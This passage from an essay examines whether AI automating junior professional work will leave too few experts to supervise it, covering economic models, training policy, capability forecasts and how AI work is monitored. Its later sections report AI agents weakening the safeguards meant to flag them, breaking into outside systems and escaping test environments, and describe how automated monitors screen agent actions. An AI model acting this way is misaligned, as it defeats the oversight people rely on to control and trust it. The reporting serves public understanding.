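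Ide finds that this is unlikely when AI is only slightly better than a novice, because replacing the novice then saves the expert little time. It is also unlikely when the work novices still do takes up most of the expert's attention. Ide thinks the early data on junior hiring fit a loss of places better than an expansion. But even if AI caused much of the fall in hiring, which is still disputed, the data don't show which experts the remaining juniors work for.

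### Would the market correct itself?

Good student loans might not solve the problem, because beginners' lack of money may not be its only cause. In the model in *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), automating junior tasks can reduce output in the long run even though people can borrow freely and labour markets work perfectly.

Automation lowers juniors' wages and raises seniors' wages. People prefer to be paid sooner, so fewer choose careers where most of the pay comes late, and fewer become experts. Total output falls when machines are just good enough for firms to adopt them, but much better machines add more output than the economy loses from having fewer experts.

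Any policy that prevents the loss makes someone worse off. Workers who are already senior when automation arrives gain the most, because they get the higher senior wage without having worked for the lower junior one. Asriyan and colleagues also found that American industries later lost more jobs if robots and software had mainly automated junior tasks rather than senior ones. This fits the model, but the data cover older technologies and don't measure expertise.

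Loans also don't help with a problem that no single firm can solve. If one law firm automates contract review, the number of good lawyers available in ten years hardly changes, but if every firm does, the effect could be large. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. In the model, people learn by doing tasks, and AI both takes over existing tasks and helps managers create new ones.

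In the model, if people can learn a great deal on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the better one, cheaper AI leads to more new tasks, so juniors learn more and become managers who create still more tasks. In the worse one, cheaper AI mainly removes the tasks juniors learn from. Firms have little reason to prefer the better state because they earn about the same profit in both, and workers bear most of the loss from the worse one. If people can't learn much on the job, there is only one possible outcome, so the economy can't get stuck in a worse one.

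Friebel, Huang and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (2026). They model firms with a fixed amount of work. With the settings from one of their simulations, a firm starts with about 41 seniors and 43 juniors. AI then makes the seniors about 70% more productive and the juniors hardly more productive. The seniors can do almost all the work, so the firm keeps about one junior. By the next period, many seniors have left and almost nobody has replaced them, so the firm needs about 40 juniors. The number of juniors then falls to 26 and rises to 31 before settling near 30.

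The ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its original level, because higher productivity doesn't change how many juniors the firm needs to replace each senior who leaves. If AI makes juniors learn faster, the ratio falls permanently, since fewer juniors can supply the same number of seniors. Either way, the firm goes back to hiring juniors. But those who look for work during the freeze become what Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort". The correction would also be slower in law than in the simulation, where a large share of juniors become seniors within one period.

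Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider a different loss, that of shared knowledge, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, for example by answering questions online. In their account, good personal advice from AI can reduce this effort so much that shared knowledge disappears. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off, while better ways of pooling human knowledge always help.

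For a profession, this would mean that juniors who stop working through problems leave fewer notes and explanations for the next generation. But Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass anything on to younger ones. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accepts that collapse is possible in the model but says it isn't guaranteed. The evidence Kallel considers is partial and includes a 25% drop in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

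### If people can learn without an expert beside them

Ide's main result depends heavily on novices learning from the expert they work with. Ide cites some evidence for this assumption from a study by Emanuel and colleagues of software engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other companies were also more likely to hire them away, which is what Becker thought would discourage firms from training.

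A first job can affect a career for years. According to Ide, Oyer found that economists who graduated in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers later. Arellano-Bover found that young Spanish workers who started at larger employers later earned more, seemingly in part because they learned more there.

These studies show that a good workplace helps, but not that people can learn only at work. The simulators and drills in the last section taught some skills without a junior job. If exercises could teach most of what a partner knows, moving associates to weaker partners would do much less harm. Ide also accepts that AI might help novices acquire tacit knowledge, though the main model leaves this out.

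Better teaching outside the firm would save the firm the cost of bringing associates to a useful level. But graduates who already knew most of the job would have less reason to accept Garicano and Rayo's bargain, working for low pay in exchange for learning the rest. This would reduce the firm's profit from training, but not the supply of lawyers.

The effect on learning also depends on which tasks AI takes. In another of Ide's extensions, automating routine tasks that involve no real contact with the expert does not harm learning. The surgical residents who spent all day changing a robot's instruments would lose little if a machine did that. An expert with fewer novices might also teach each of them better, which would offset some of the loss in Ide's main model.

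### Making trainees or the public pay

Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after their training. This helps only if the firm can enforce the agreement, which is the same difficulty the chef had with the cook. Trainees would also have to commit before they know what the training will be worth, which AI makes harder to predict.

The best-known example of public funding is the American medical residency. The US government gives teaching hospitals more than $20 billion a year to train doctors, according to Mansell and Rhoads's *Evaluating a new Senate proposal to reform residency funding* (2025). They think the system underperforms because the country produces only about eight new doctors a year for every 100,000 people.

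Part of the trouble came from a federal panel's warning in the early 1980s of a large surplus of doctors, which never appeared. Medical schools froze their enrolment for 25 years, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of residency places that Medicare funds, as the Niskanen Center recounts. Gottlieb and Nicholson (2026), in *Physician Competition*, find that such limits still restrict entry and bring high returns to those who get a place. A government that paid for legal residencies would have to guess how many lawyers the country will need in fifteen years without knowing how much legal work AI will be doing by then.

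In the Brookings article, Kinder proposes residencies for office professions but doesn't want taxpayers to fund them. Firms that automate entry-level roles would instead pay into a common fund that supports residencies across industries. No such fund exists yet. Creating one would require a way to identify which firms had automated a role, because a new company that has never employed juniors hasn't removed any jobs, even if it takes all its business from firms that once trained people.

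Britain's apprenticeship levy avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on automation. Larger employers pay a small tax on their payroll and can get it back only by spending it on approved training. This eases Becker's problem, since a firm that hires other firms' trainees still pays the levy. Singapore subsidizes training instead. According to Silicon Continent, its SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. In the invented accounts above, a 90% refund on a $250,000 salary would be $225,000, which would cover most of the firm's $300,000 loss.

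Subsidies can also pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and neither scheme necessarily gives juniors a good teacher. Ide's model suggests subsidising only junior posts that come with skilled mentors, because a subsidy for any junior post could fill posts at weaker firms. The targeted subsidy would be hard to administer because officials would have to judge who the best mentors are.

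Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing the creation of new tasks at the same rate. They warn against a general tax on AI because it would also discourage the uses that give juniors more to learn. But a firm that uses the same AI model to draft contracts and to develop a new service could easily argue that most of its AI spending was on the new service.

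The most drastic proposal follows from the model of shared knowledge. The MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That would sacrifice a great deal based on a model whose central mechanism has so little evidence behind it.

### Firms that are hiring more juniors

Some employers are hiring juniors to protect their own supply of experts. IMD's *How to build judgment when AI does the work* (2026), from a Swiss business school, reports that IBM planned to triple its graduate hiring in 2026. IBM warned that hiring fewer juniors now could leave it short of experienced managers within a few years. IBM has also changed junior developers' work so that they spend less time on routine code and more with clients and other teams.

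Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, has called the idea of replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", and asked how a company would manage in ten years if nobody had learned anything. Dropbox is also taking on 25% more interns and graduates, but because it values young people's familiarity with AI. Its hiring could fall again if older staff catch up.

If Becker is right, IBM's rivals will hire many of the people it trains. IBM may still profit from training them if much of what they learn is specific to IBM, such as how its products fit together or whom to ask when one fails. In an extension of their model, Friebel and colleagues find that when people promoted from within are more productive than outsiders, a firm that stops hiring juniors loses value because it can't make up for it by hiring outsiders later. A large company with its own systems therefore has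 a stronger reason to train juniors than a small law firm whose associates could do the same work at another firm.

IMD also reports that some companies keep certain tasks away from AI so that juniors can learn from them. This is the simplest way to preserve hands-on work, but it slows output, and a competitor that automates everything can charge less. Clients who refuse to pay for an associate's contract review are unlikely to pay extra because the associate is learning from it.

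## Will human supervisors still be needed when today's beginners are senior?

Nobody can say with confidence. Beginners in medicine, law and software take roughly five to eleven years to become senior, and some forecasters give about even odds that AI will beat the best human experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027. But the same forecasters doubt that anyone will be able to trust such AI by then. Training some beginners is a sensible precaution, because a profession that runs short of experts takes years to produce more.

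### Ten years to make a partner

The times below are rough but typical.

| Beginner in late 2026 | Usual path | Senior in about |
|---|---|---|
| American medical student | Four years of medical school, then three to seven as a resident | 2033–2037 |
| Associate at a large American law firm | Eight to ten years to partner | 2034–2036 |
| Junior programmer | Five to eight years to a senior post | 2031–2034 |

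A shortage would appear even later. Suppose a law firm stops hiring associates today. Its current associates keep becoming partners for about ten years, so the number of partners holds steady until 2036. If the partners' ages are spread evenly between 35 and 60, 4% of the original number then retire each year and nobody replaces them. By 2041 the firm has lost a fifth of its partners. If it starts hiring again that year, the new associates become partners in 2051, when the firm has lost three-fifths of its partners.

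AI therefore has at least ten years to make the missing partners unnecessary. But if it doesn't, the firm can't fix the problem quickly.

AI is changing much faster than beginners become senior. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

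How often coding agents succeed depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A supervisor has to know which kind of task they are supervising.

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to an estimate that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

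In these figures, AI is taking over work much faster than it is taking over the checking. The figures also come from AI companies, whose staff know the tools unusually well, so they are a poor guide to when a hospital or a law firm could rely on AI to the same extent.

### Forecasts for 2027, and their critics

Much of the case for the earliest forecasts rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

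In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who started medical school this autumn would still be in their second year at the end of 2027.

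There are good reasons to doubt these dates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only AI research. People who expect slower progress usually argue that AI will still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. This matters a great deal for doctors and lawyers. An AI company can run an experiment overnight, but it can take ten years to learn whether a contract will cause a dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue instead that AI will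 spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

The forecasts also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update barely changed its forecasts, but three months later it revised them because of an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance under even its most aggressive model. The forecasters could be surprised again, in either direction.

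But forecasters could be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will outperform top experts before today's beginners are senior. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast. If AI that outperforms top experts takes five times as long as Lifland and colleagues expect, it will arrive around 2032, before today's new associate makes partner.

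Even an AI that is a better lawyer than any partner might still need supervision, because it could be unsafe to leave alone. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend.

The partner might not be much use as the AI's supervisor, though. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *The Training Ladder Problem*, Garicano says the turning point comes when people can no longer improve the AI's output. If the AI is a better lawyer than the partner, a partner who overrules it will usually make the work worse. So the need for some kind of human control could outlast the need for people who learned law by reading contracts.

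### Trusting AI like a compiler

The need for human supervisors could end if AI becomes so reliable that checking its work is a waste of time. Programmers already trust compilers this way. A compiler translates code written in a language such as C into instructions for the computer. Few programmers can read those instructions, and hardly anyone checks them.

The published standard for a programming language sets out precisely what a valid program must do, so people can agree on whether a compiler has translated one wrongly. A compiler also normally does the same thing every time, so a programmer who finds a fault can show it to the compiler's maintainers, who can add a test to make sure it doesn't return. Millions of people run the same compiler on very different programs, so somebody usually finds a serious fault early.

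Compilers still make mistakes. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by testing them on randomly generated programs. Programmers trust compilers because such bugs seldom affect ordinary programs.

Some AI work can be checked directly. If an AI translates an old payroll program into a newer language, the company can run both versions on the same records and compare every payslip. Machine-checked proofs are an even better example, because a program verifies every step. Copying names and dates out of contracts is somewhat harder to check, but a firm can measure the AI's error rate on contracts it has already read.

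The instruction "Find anything that could stop this sale" is very different. Nobody can list in advance everything the answer should include, and the AI may give a different answer if the partner rewords the question or the supplier updates the model. Wide use also helps less in finding errors, because a lawyer who never learns that the tool missed a clause can't report it.

A model that can do research mathematics can still get a sign wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Formal proofs can catch such errors in mathematics, but most professions have no equivalent.

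If contract review became like compiling, the profession would still need a few people who could read contracts unaided, just as somebody has to maintain compilers. It could choose and train those people without making every new lawyer review three hundred contracts.

### AI that checks AI

The other way is for AI to do the checking, which it already does on a scale that people couldn't match. KSL reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated system screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, it must have blocked over 21,000 of them.

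A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent (about one in 2,000) to people, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

When machines do the first round of checks, people still decide what counts as a problem, judge the cases passed up to them, and work out what went wrong. They also need to review a random sample of the cases the machines cleared, to find out what the checks miss. This takes fewer people, but the cases they see are harder and they get less routine practice to prepare for them, a problem Bainbridge also described among plant operators.

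As with second opinions, adding more AI checkers does little about the mistakes they share. Suppose one error in twenty is undetectable to all of them, perhaps because they learned from similar data, and each checker independently misses one in ten of the rest. Three checkers together would miss about 5.1% of errors, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

People can help supervise AI because they miss different errors than it does. TokenFeed reports that Anthropic found an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the coding issues that human reviewers had missed. A useful comparison would also count the issues that people catch and the AI misses.

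An AI checker also has to be protected from tampering by the AI it checks. OpenAI reported on 20 October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The danger grows if AI systems build their successors, because a fault in one could pass to the next. Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could then become "more frequent but less understood", according to The Decoder.

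### Why people may still have to check

One reason to keep human supervisors is that someone has to be legally responsible for the work. A client can sue a law firm and a regulator can take away a doctor's licence, but a language model can't be sued or lose a licence. European law will also require competent people to oversee some AI systems. However, legal responsibility may only guarantee that a person signs off on the work, since a law partner can approve a contract without being able to judge it. Lawmakers could also later decide to accept an AI company's insurance instead of requiring a responsible person.

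People also have to choose what the work is for. An AI might estimate a 5% chance that the largest customer will leave after a merger, but the buyer has to decide whether closing the deal by Friday is worth that risk. The buyer can make this choice without being a lawyer, but one who doesn't know what to ask may still need an experienced lawyer to explain what is at stake.

Rare failures are a weaker reason to keep human supervisors than they seem. If a tool misses a serious problem in one contract out of 10,000, a firm that reviews 30,000 contracts a year will miss about three. Each could cost millions. But having a partner reread all 30,000 would be expensive, and the partner might still miss some of the problems because people are bad at finding rare errors. The firm would do better to have experts examine the few contracts where a mistake would cost the most.

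Security incidents in 2026 are a more pressing reason to keep people in charge. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, researchers revealed that an agent had got into DseWiki, a German website for programmers, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI同日发布两份文件* (吕, 2026). EconoTimes reports that California then sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments.

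Possible problems also come up in everyday work at Anthropic, where monitoring flags roughly one or two in every thousand agent activities for further review, IT之家 reports. A flag does not necessarily mean the agent did anything wrong.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory's alignment and monitoring were reliable enough for it to responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. The admission is more credible because his company has a commercial interest in going faster.

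These incidents are strong evidence that AI still needs human control, but weaker evidence that it needs more trained lawyers, since a security engineer is more likely than a merger lawyer to notice an agent breaking into a website. The case for junior work is strongest in software, where it may take someone who can read the code to notice that an agent has quietly weakened a safeguard.

### Training people who may not be needed

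A firm deciding whether to train an associate has to weigh the risk of paying to train a supervisor it never needs against the risk of needing a supervisor later and not having one.

Suppose training an associate costs the firm $600,000 more than the associate brings in, which is two years of the $300,000 annual loss in the earlier accounts. The firm should train the associate if the probability that they will be needed, multiplied by the cost of not having them, exceeds $600,000.

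| Cost of lacking one supervisor | Train if the chance of needing them is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 60% |
| $3 million | 20% |
| $12 million | 5% |

Supervisors are "needed" here if checking AI's work still takes an expert and no cheaper method would have produced that expert. If these conditions are independent and have a 50% and a 40% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 20%. At that probability, training is worthwhile only if lacking a needed supervisor would cost more than $3 million.

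Disagreements about AI's progress are therefore often about the first probability, while arguments for simulators are about the second. Someone who is 95% sure that AI will need no expert checking by 2036 should still train people where a missing expert could cost more than $12 million, as long as no other training would work. Some hospitals and power stations might meet that test, but most contract review wouldn't.

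The calculation leaves out the associate, who could spend ten years preparing for a job that disappears. Medical students have even more to lose, since many borrow heavily. But training is rarely a complete waste, because someone who understands contracts can use that knowledge in other work.

It also treats the choice as all or nothing. A firm can stop training in any year but can't get back the years it missed, so keeping a smaller intake is valuable while the future of AI is unclear. If the law firm in the first example had kept hiring half as many associates, it would have lost 30% of its partners by 2051 instead of 60%.

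Software companies can take a bigger risk than medicine can, even though AI is advancing fastest in software. If they stop training beginners and later find they still need human supervisors, they can replace the missing seniors in five to eight years. Medicine would need seven to eleven years, and patients would be harmed in the meantime.
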